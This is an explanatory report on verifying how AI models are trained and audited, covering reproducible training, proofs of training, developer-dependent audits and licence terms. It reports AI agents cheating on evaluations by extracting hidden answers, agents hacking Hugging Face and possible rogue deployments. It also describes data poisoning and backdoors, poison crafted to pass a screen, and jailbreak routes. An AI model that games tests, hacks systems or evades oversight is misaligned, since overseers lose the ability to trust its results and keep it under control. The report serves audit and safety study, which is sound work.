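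An auditor who repeats a developer's training and gets different weights can't tell whether the developer lied or the hardware just added numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In one proposed method, *proof-of-learning*, the developer saves checkpoints during training so that an auditor can rerun parts of it and see whether the results come close. However, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites work showing that a dishonest developer can forge such proofs by exploiting the tolerance for rounding errors. The paper instead proposes that the developer give the auditor extra information that cancels out the hardware differences, though the auditor still has to repeat the training.

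Bugs can make reruns diverge too. While preparing for Marin's large run, Dial's team found that an error in a calculation split across GPUs could make the size of one weight matrix collapse. This happened in about one run in ten, at roughly one step in 10,000. The team fixed the error before launch, but reading the recipe would not have revealed it.

### How OPEN-1B makes training repeatable

OPEN-1B avoids the problem by making every calculation give bit-for-bit identical results on any supported hardware, so an auditor can demand an exact match. Supported hardware includes Intel-type and ARM processors, Nvidia GPUs and Apple's chips.

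Gensyn's library, RepOps, does every sum in one fixed order. It also removes other differences between chips. Chips can compute *a* × *b* + *c* by rounding once at the end or by rounding after each operation, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes other chips do the same. It calculates each random number directly from a starting value, or *seed*, and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how a chip divides the work.

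The training data also has to arrive in the same order. Ordinary data loaders change the order when the number of GPUs changes. Gensyn defined a single stream of text that depends only on the data and the seed, which is 42. The seed determines which source supplies the next document, the order of the files within each source and the order of the documents within each file. The program cuts the stream into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. In a cluster of *R* GPUs, number *r* takes window *m* whenever

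$$m \bmod R = r.$$

GPU 5 processes windows 5, 53, 101 and so on in a cluster of 48 GPUs, and windows 5, 29, 53 and so on in a cluster of 24. In both cases, the cluster as a whole processes the same windows in the same step.

After each training step, Gensyn computed a hash of the data, weights, gradients and optimiser state (the running averages the training program uses to adjust each weight). An auditor with one machine checks a step as follows:

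1. Load the weights and optimiser state from before the step.
2. Rebuild the step's text from the seed and the published data.
3. Compute the gradients that each of the 48 GPUs would have computed, one GPU at a time, and add them up in the cluster's order.
4. Update the weights, hash the result and compare it with the published hash.

If Gensyn had secretly added a document at step 40,000, the declared data would not produce the weights the cluster reached. Gensyn could have published a false hash for that step, but then the next step would not follow from it. Either way, the published record would contain a step that an auditor could not reproduce.

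The run partly tested the system. Engineering problems interrupted training several times, and restarting from earlier checkpoints let Gensyn compare hashes for the repeated steps. Donaghy and colleagues don't report how many steps outsiders have checked.

### What repeatable training costs

Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on six rented machines with eight H100s each. The run took 29.5 days, of which 27.8 were spent training. PyTorch, the standard software, would process text 5.2 times as fast on the same cluster according to the headline comparison, which leaves out hashing. Hashing took about six seconds of every step. With it included, the cluster processed 169,400 tokens per second, compared with 1,136,000 for PyTorch. PyTorch would therefore have been about 6.7 times as fast and finished the training in just over four days.

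The comparison also mixes number formats, because Gensyn ran most of OPEN-1B's multiplications in 8-bit integers to save time, while the PyTorch version used 16-bit numbers. When both used 16 bits, reproducible training was 8.8 times slower than the PyTorch version on six machines and 12.2 times slower on one. The 8-bit format made the model somewhat worse at predicting text. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate most of the hashing overhead by moving that work to the GPUs, so the slowdown may shrink.

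Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on only 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what Ai2 used for OLMo 2 1B, because training was so slow. OPEN-1B averages 25.4 on benchmarks where OLMo 2 1B averages 31.9. On MMLU it scores 25.9%, barely better than guessing. An audit can prove how Gensyn pretrained OPEN-1B, but the model is so weak that it has hardly any dangerous abilities to make claims about.

Doing the same for a large model would be very expensive. Marin planned about 80 days of training for its 535-billion-parameter model, and a fivefold slowdown would extend that to more than a year. Checking would also be harder, because at 16 bytes per parameter, replaying one step would take about 8.6 TB of memory, or 30 B300 chips. OPEN-1B has only 1.6 billion parameters, so a single GPU can replay its steps.

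The audit covers only pretraining. Gensyn released a base model, which has had no training in following instructions or refusing requests. A company could pretrain a model in this way and then fine-tune it in secret, and the record would not show the fine-tuning.

Auditors also have to rely on RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues call a "proprietary library". A bug in RepOps may affect both the original run and the replay, so that the two still agree. An independent library that followed the same rules and reached the same hashes would be much more convincing. Outsiders should do the checking because Gensyn has a commercial reason to promote this approach, though that isn't a reason to doubt the mathematics. The company is building a market where people rent out computers to strangers, and it needs a way to verify the work those computers do.

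### How many steps auditors need to check

Replaying one step from the main part of the run on a single H100 would take at least 15 minutes, judging by the speed Gensyn measured without hashing. Replaying the whole run would take about 21,000 hours, or 2.4 years. At the H200 price of $6.88 an hour, that would cost roughly $145,000. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many auditors to share the work, each certifying some of the steps.

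Until they have covered everything, the protection depends on chance. If auditors check each step with probability *f*, independently, and the developer altered *k* steps, the chance of catching at least one alteration is

$$1 - (1-f)^k.$$

With *f* = 0.1, auditors would have a 10% chance of catching a single altered step and a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of fifty. A developer who wanted to cheat would therefore alter as few steps as possible. A typical step of OPEN-1B's training contains about 3,500 documents, so even one step could include many poisoned ones. It isn't clear that a model would retain the effect of a single altered step through the rest of training, but it would have less time to forget one near the end. Auditors should probably check all of the last few thousand steps and sample the rest.

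The formula also assumes that auditors choose steps independently, which may be impractical. Gensyn published full checkpoints only every 100 steps, so an auditor checking step 150 presumably has to replay the run from step 100. Checking whole stretches of 100 steps makes more sense, and each takes about 25 hours on an H100. Then *f* is the share of stretches checked and *k* is the number of stretches that contain an alteration. If a developer altered fifty steps within one stretch, auditors who checked a tenth of the stretches would have only a 10% chance of finding any of the alterations.

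Auditors would also need to coordinate. If volunteers picked stretches of the training run at random, about 37% of the stretches would still be unchecked after as many picks as there are stretches. Volunteers would also have to trust each other's reports or repeat some of the work, because someone could certify a stretch without replaying it.

### Other proofs of training

Other methods try to prove something about training without an exact replay, or without showing the auditor the data.

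| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Reruns of parts of the training come close to the saved checkpoints | Developers can exploit the tolerance for rounding errors |
| Proof of training data | The declared data probably produced the weights | It can miss a few poisoned documents |
| Exact replay | The declared data and code produced exactly these weights | Training is several times slower, and auditors must repeat the work |
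| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The developer followed a stated procedure on data that stays secret | Far too slow for large models |
| Attested training | Approved code ran on the declared data and produced these weights | Auditors must trust the chip maker and the chip's security |

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. It could suit a developer that wants to keep its training data private, but the developer has to prove every step of training, including the gradients. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, a fairly small image-recognition network. Even at that speed, proving OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps would take 2.3 years, and each of those steps involves far more computation than a VGG-11 step.

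Liang and colleagues' own system proves only how a finished model scores on a test. The developer first commits to the weights, much like publishing a hash of them. The auditor chooses the test questions after that, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the model and sends back a score with a proof that the committed weights produced it, without showing the auditor the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. The proof covers a copy of the model rounded to whole numbers, and the timings leave out some parts of the full calculation.

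Despite its name, zkLLMPoT (zero-knowledge proof of training) doesn't prove how a model was trained. It adds very little for open-weight models, since anyone can run the test directly. It would be more useful for closed models, where auditors otherwise can't tell whether the company tested the model it sells. Auditors of open-weight models could still follow its order by writing their questions after the developer has published the weights.

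*Attested training* looks more practical for large models. The developer trains inside a protected part of a chip that is meant to be tamper-proof. The chip computes a hash of the program it loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified, and the program records hashes of the data it used and the weights it produced. Anyone with the published code, data and weights can then check them against these hashes. Zingg and colleagues report that this has worked only for small models and fine-tuning so far, mainly because protected hardware was limited, but Nvidia's newer GPUs now support it. The auditor has to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the developer. That is an improvement if the two are independent, but it helps less with a model like Nemotron, because Nvidia both develops the model and makes the chips.

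### How published data can hide harm

If an exact replay proves that OPEN-1B trained on the declared data and nothing else, an auditor knows which documents the model was trained on. But nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from 332 million documents, so Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they argue that the auditor can then be certain which biases the model may have.

An attacker can exploit this through *data poisoning*, which means planting documents that teach a model harmful behaviour. Often the aim is a *backdoor*, which makes the model behave normally until a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Zingg and colleagues cite several results that show why poison is hard to find. A few documents can be enough to poison a model. The harmful text doesn't have to appear in the data word for word, and attackers can encrypt it so that only the trigger phrase unlocks it. In theory,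 somebody could plant a backdoor that no auditor could detect even with full access to the weights.

The number of documents makes the search even harder. If an automated screen flagged one harmless document in 1,000, it would flag about 332,000 documents in Gensyn's collection. Even if the screen also flagged a few hundred poisoned documents, reviewers could easily miss them among the harmless ones.

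An auditor who reads a model's training data may not catch the examples that make it unsafe. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen but make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would behave in ways its developers didn't intend. They let Claude test its data against the screen repeatedly, and it eventually succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. An auditor might see no reason to object to those stories. But Claude had a big advantage over someone who posts poisoned pages on the web, who usually can't test them against a developer's private screen.

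A model trained on another model's outputs can also pick up some of that model's traits, according to research cited by Zingg and colleagues. Much of Nemotron's mathematics and coding data came from other models, whose developers may not have published how they trained them. A fully open model can therefore inherit a fault whose origin only another company can investigate.

Even when an auditor finds poisoned data, it may not be clear who poisoned it. The developer may have planted it or collected it from a web page that somebody else had poisoned. Developers can also influence a model through the order of its training data, without adding anything. Zingg and colleagues suggest that a developer publish a hash of its full dataset, then use a public source of random numbers to decide which documents to train on and in what order. A dishonest developer would then have to plant more poisoned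 data to be sure that enough was selected, which would make it easier to find.

Zingg and colleagues conclude that publishing a model's data and weights "does not meaningfully help in detecting poisoned models". This is probably right for now when the backdoor is unknown. But once somebody notices strange behaviour, an auditor can search the published data for a cause and test that explanation by retraining. Auditors can also screen the data again when better methods appear. A closed dataset can have the same hidden problems, but outsiders have fewer ways to investigate them.

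### What attackers gain from full openness

Publishing everything also helps attackers. Jailbreaks often work more easily in languages that are rare in a model's training data, perhaps because the model has learned enough of the language to answer but not enough to recognise a harmful request. An attacker who has the data can count how much text is in each language and pick the most promising one. If the developer publishes its data filter, somebody planning to poison the next model can test poisoned data against it first, much as Claude did in Anthropic's experiment.

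Zingg and colleagues argue that openness currently favours attackers, because attackers need only one success, while developers have no quick and reliable way to repair a model. Software companies can fix a flaw and send everyone an update, but an attacker who has downloaded a model can keep using the vulnerable copy. Methods for removing one behaviour from a model also often just hide it.

Most of this advantage comes from the weights, though, which an open-weight developer has already published. The data seems to add relatively little. An attacker who doesn't know which languages are rare can try twenty of them in an afternoon, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away without studying the data. The filter is a more serious concern. Zingg and colleagues describe filtering as one of the few safeguards that still work after a developer releases the weights, so an attacker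 who learned to get around it would do lasting damage.

Developers also have legal reasons to withhold data. Anyone who finds their own copyrighted or personal material in a published dataset has proof that the developer used it. Zingg and colleagues report that the threat of lawsuits has led developers to publish less.

A developer can let auditors check its training data without making that data public. Moonshot could publish hashes of K3.1 Pro's training data and of its filter, then let a few vetted auditors examine the data, the filter and the documents it removed. The hashes would prevent Moonshot from later substituting different data or a different filter undetected, and attackers would learn nothing from them. The auditors would still have no proof that K3.1 Pro's weights came from that data, but they could check whether the filter removed what Moonshot says it did, which nobody can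 find out by downloading the model.

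## Audits that depend on the developer

If Moonshot let a few vetted auditors examine K3.1 Pro's training data, it would be doing what Anthropic and OpenAI already do with some of their internal records. An audit that depends on the developer can cover things outsiders cannot download, such as unreleased models and how a company's own staff use them. But the developer decides what the auditor sees and usually has some control over what the public reads. These terms vary widely and affect how much readers should trust the result.

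### Levels of access and assurance

Terms such as "black-box" and "white-box" describe only an evaluator's access to the model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also consider what the company tells the evaluator and how much time it allows. They combine these into three Access Levels (AL1 to AL3), which they think match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

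| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, the model's written reasoning, checkpoints, a version without refusal training, the option to switch filters off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, control of sampling, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, direct access to the filters |
| Information | Topics excluded from the training data, the system prompt, the company's statements about its own tests, a description of its safeguards | How the company ran its own tests, sampling settings, tool configurations | A detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
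| Time | At least 20 business days | The same minimum | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify it as white-box, so it is safer to compare the types of access each paper lists than the labels it uses.

Outside evaluators sometimes don't get even AL1 access, which calls for about four weeks of testing. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only one week. They could run tests they already had, but they could rarely build new ones or rerun those that failed. Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 70% of the time. Asking it ten times gives an estimate with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 10}$, or about 14 percentage points, while reading the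 token probabilities gives the 70% from one query. This works less well when the model reasons first, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning it happened to write.

Someone who downloads Kimi K3 has nearly all the model access that AL3 calls for, and no deadline. But they can't start before the release, and they probably get less information about Moonshot's training data and internal tests than AL1 calls for.

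In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) focus on how far a reader still has to trust the company. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which they considered the best that existing audits achieved, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors get more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole, since harm can also come from weak security or from a model that only its staff use. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any company deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

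The paper recommends AAL-1 for every developer of frontier systems, which it defines as systems no more than a year behind the best. K3.1 Pro is about three months behind, so it would qualify as a frontier system. Publishing its weights would not meet the recommendation, because auditors would also have to examine confidential material. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which carry out such assessments and would get more work if companies followed the advice. Still, auditors do need confidential material to check claims about a company's conduct, because nobody can test those claims from the weights.

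Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit of a company's system can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the system. Downloaded weights don't change, although people may later find better ways to attack them.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June 2026 in METR's *Updates*, is an example of an audit of a single closed model. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model through an API, an interface that lets programs query it. METR also received the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one with some safeguards removed. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its agent software and updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk.

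METR tried to measure the model's *time horizon*. This is the length of software task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's method fits a curve to the results, so that the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

where *h* is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The answer depended on how METR treated cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. Leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400.

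METR considered none of these figures reliable. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. With no usable result from its own test, METR relied more on evidence chosen by the company under review.

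METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its text. METR says that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that it did not change METR's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that relied on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

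OpenAI says it has given outside teams early checkpoints since GPT-4 and lets them use their own methods. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment that looked for deception and sabotage in GPT-5.6 Sol and compared it with pre-release checkpoints. Auditors without this access could make that comparison only if the developer published the checkpoints.

### Four companies in one report

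METR had more editorial freedom in an earlier pilot. For a month from 16 February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. In its public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring. Nobody could have answered that question from published weights, because it concerns unreleased models and each company's own defences.

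METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company approved which of its confidential information METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

Two other terms weakened the result. Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its information, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. If a quarter of the private reports described a serious problem and half of those companies left, only one in seven of the remaining companies would have a serious problem, and the industry would look safer than it was. Companies could also redact information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

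METR also admits that it held back to protect its relationships with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main findings, which most careful researchers would do anyway. Its decision to avoid inviting comparisons between companies hurt readers more, because they can't tell from the report which of the four monitored its agents best.

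### Redacted evidence at Anthropic

METR went much deeper in the assessment of Anthropic that it published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's report, lists what Anthropic shared: data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for future ones, and interviews with staff. The material covered three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

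METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Unreleased models were important to this finding. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change in pace. An audit of released models might therefore have missed the acceleration.

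METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also said that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. The redactions are more serious because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second auditor might reach a different conclusion, and the public can't tell how likely that is.

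Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious because faster progress elsewhere would add to the risk METR was studying. But that reason would also justify letting a second vetted auditor read the evidence in private, which would at least show whether two experts agreed.

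Redactions don't always do as much damage as they did in November, when METR had to tell readers that they were missing important evidence. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The report contained five redactions, and METR (2026) judged that publishing those passages would have had downsides for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. A reader who trusts METR loses little from these redactions.

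METR depends on Anthropic for access but has still criticised the company. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it had problems with sample size and framing. In November, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report and found that the public one understated the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. These criticisms are good evidence that METR can publish unwelcome findings, but they can't show how many findings it softened or left out.

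### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators now work inside a developer's offices, an arrangement known as *embedded evaluation*. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The researchers could not independently disclose any redactions.

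The two nonprofits also investigated a break-in that July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the work took six days over three visits. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. An auditor who relies on a developer's records can ask for missing material only after noticing that it is missing. The researchers also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings but said they made some of their choices because they feared discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents.

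In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

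Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

1. Evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions in public.
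3. Evaluators have access like an employee's, with similar publication rights to the second tier.

METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto their findings.

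These are the strongest publication rights of any arrangement described here, but Anthropic decides who gets them. New evaluators, whose reliability the public has had little chance to judge, are the least free to publish. A favourable first-tier review is weaker evidence than the same review from METR, because Anthropic could have refused to approve an unfavourable one.

OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings. Outside evaluators had apparently not tried white-box access on any closed model when Charnock and colleagues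 wrote in January, so Goodfire's work could be an important step.

The most detailed terms are Apollo Research's, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, publish two reports and assess four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. On that claim, Apollo will probably be able to say only that it found no attempts in the records it examined.

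OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

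Critics point out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which includes her criticism, also reports that if employees outside a pre-approved list contact Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with them. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects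 to deepen the relationships.

That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, and there are good reasons to keep some of Slack private. The limits on conversations are harder to defend, because employees can tell an auditor what the official records leave out, as somebody might have done when the Hugging Face transcripts were incomplete. An employee who has to go through OpenAI first is less likely to volunteer anything that would embarrass the company.

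### Five tests of independence

An audit's independence depends on who chooses the question, supplies the tools, pays for the work, and controls publication, and on who else can repeat the work. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 are useful to compare because each examined one model in the summer of 2026.

METR and CAISI, rather than the developers, chose what to test, but their access limited what they could investigate. METR measured time horizons, and CAISI tested hacking, biology and resistance to hijacking. METR says that checking whether models are learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring would require deep access to internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation doesn't provide. CAISI could study GLM-5.2's weights freely but could learn very little about how Z.ai trained them.

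METR used its own tasks, but OpenAI supplied the API and the railfree version. METR had no copy of the weights to check whether the API was running the model OpenAI released. CAISI followed Z.ai's recommended settings but ran the weights on servers it controlled, so it could have changed any setting it distrusted. Even outside auditors may need another company's tools, as Agarwal did to grade Kimi K3's answers.

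METR is funded mostly by donations and has taken no money from AI companies, though they give it a significant amount of free model access. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably pay for ordinary queries. But it could not buy access to an unreleased model without safeguards at any price, and the fear of losing such access may influence an evaluator more than money would. American taxpayers fund CAISI, which is part of the US Commerce Department. It therefore doesn't depend on Z.ai for funding, but that doesn't make it neutral about a Chinese competitor.

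**Who controls publication.** OpenAI could have blocked any of METR's conclusions that relied on confidential information. Z.ai had no such power over CAISI.

People who want to repeat the work can query the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol for as long as OpenAI offers it, but they need OpenAI's permission to test the railfree version or read the raw reasoning. Anyone with suitable hardware can keep running GLM-5.2, but they can't repeat all of CAISI's assessment because CAISI kept its hacking requests private.

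CAISI was clearly more independent of the developer in publishing its results, and its work is easier to repeat. The difference in how independently they chose their questions is smaller. Brundage and colleagues propose making developer-dependent auditors more independent by having them disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. These measures would reduce the pressure on an auditor, but others still couldn't repeat the work without the same access.

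### Closed models with the filters off

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 depended partly on developers. To compare GLM-5.2's abilities with those of American closed models, CAISI arranged to test the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off.

These arrangements grew out of voluntary agreements. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI by 2024, when it and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute) tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Charnock and colleagues report that the two companies later gave CAISI and UK AISI several versions of their filters and explained how the filters worked and what weaknesses they were known to have. The companies made similar concessions to each other in 2025, when both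 relaxed some external safeguards while testing each other's models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

This hybrid compares abilities more fairly, but outsiders can rerun only the public tests on GLM-5.2 and have to trust the closed models' unfiltered scores. CAISI also has to trust that each company supplied the same model it sells, minus the filters. It could partly check this by comparing the public and unfiltered versions on harmless tasks, much as auditors check endpoints. But matching answers would not be conclusive, because a company could supply a version that differed only on dangerous tasks.

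### How the two kinds of audit compare

| | Developer-dependent audit | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| Models it can test | Unreleased models, private checkpoints, versions without safeguards | Published models, and copies the auditor modifies |
| Access to the model | Whatever the developer grants, often an API | Full white-box access to published weights |
| Other evidence | Internal use, incident records, training code and data, staff | Whatever the developer or others have published |
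| Time | Days to months, as agreed with the developer | No deadline, but work on the weights starts at release |
| Control of the report | The developer can usually redact it and sometimes has to approve it | The developer has no control |
| Who can repeat it | People to whom the developer gives the same access | Anyone with the hardware, skill and test materials |
| Main weakness | The developer may withhold evidence, and the auditor may soften findings to keep access | The auditor may lack the resources or information to find a problem |

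An outside audit is usually better evidence for claims about a released model's abilities or refusals if the auditor has enough hardware and skill, because a sceptical reader can rerun it. An audit that depends on the developer may be the only way to check claims about incidents, internal use or unreleased models, and readers should look at its terms before its conclusions. An audit that the developer could have stopped is most convincing when its findings are unfavourable to the developer.

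An open-weight developer could allow both. OpenAI did so to a limited extent with gpt-oss, when it let METR review its fine-tuning tests before publishing the weights. The large Chinese developers don't seem to have done the same since. The 2026 entries in METR's list of updates include eight reviews or evaluations of particular companies' work, six of Anthropic's and two of OpenAI's. None covers Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek. Anyone can test the weights these companies release, but outsiders can still see little of how they train their models or use them internally.

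## Legal permission, timing and the risks of openness

An auditor who has downloaded a model still needs permission to test it. The last premise in the argument for independent checking is that outsiders may test the model and publish their findings without anyone's consent, early enough to matter. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 comes close to granting that permission. Timing is the bigger problem, because the fullest tests of K3 could start only after the weights had been released and could not be recalled.

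### What the Kimi K3 licence allows

The Kimi K3 License lets anyone use, copy, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model free of charge. It doesn't prohibit jailbreaks, restrict what users publish or require them to report their findings to Moonshot. It also has no clause that lets Moonshot cancel it, so an auditor who publishes an embarrassing result can keep testing. Most users only have to obey the law and keep the copyright notice with any copy they share.

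Kimi K3's licence sets two conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Internal use is exempt from both conditions, but only if the model's outputs aren't shared with third parties, and an auditor who publishes transcripts is sharing them. This makes no difference to a university that doesn't sell access to models, but it could matter to Google or Microsoft. If either published K3's answers in a report meant to promote its own model, Moonshot could argue that this was a commercial use.

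The hosting condition also affects auditors who can't run K3 themselves. It covers fine-tuning as well as ordinary queries, so a company like Thinking Machines would need Moonshot's agreement to let customers fine-tune K3 if its revenue were high enough. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it. Moonshot therefore has some say over where auditors can rent access to K3, though not over what they do with their own copies. This doesn't seem to have kept hosts away so far, as seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day the weights came out (Willison, 2026).

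Some developers also restrict how people may use a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. A ban on adversarial testing would probably be no more effective against attackers, but it would stop honest auditors with legal departments from doing such tests.

### How endpoint terms differ

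The rules are much stricter for people who use somebody else's service. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) covers the company's websites and apps but not its developer API. It allows research but prohibits automated scripts, large numbers of similar requests, unauthorised probing of the service for weaknesses, and reverse engineering of the models. It also prohibits "malicious" attacks such as jailbreaks. An auditor could argue that a good-faith test isn't malicious, but Moonshot decides whether it is and can close the account without notice.

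To support a claimed failure rate below 1 in 10,000, an auditor would run 30,000 trials, which would break at least two of these rules on this service. Moonshot may also use customers' inputs and outputs to improve its models unless they ask it not to, so an auditor's private test questions might be used to train the next version of Kimi.

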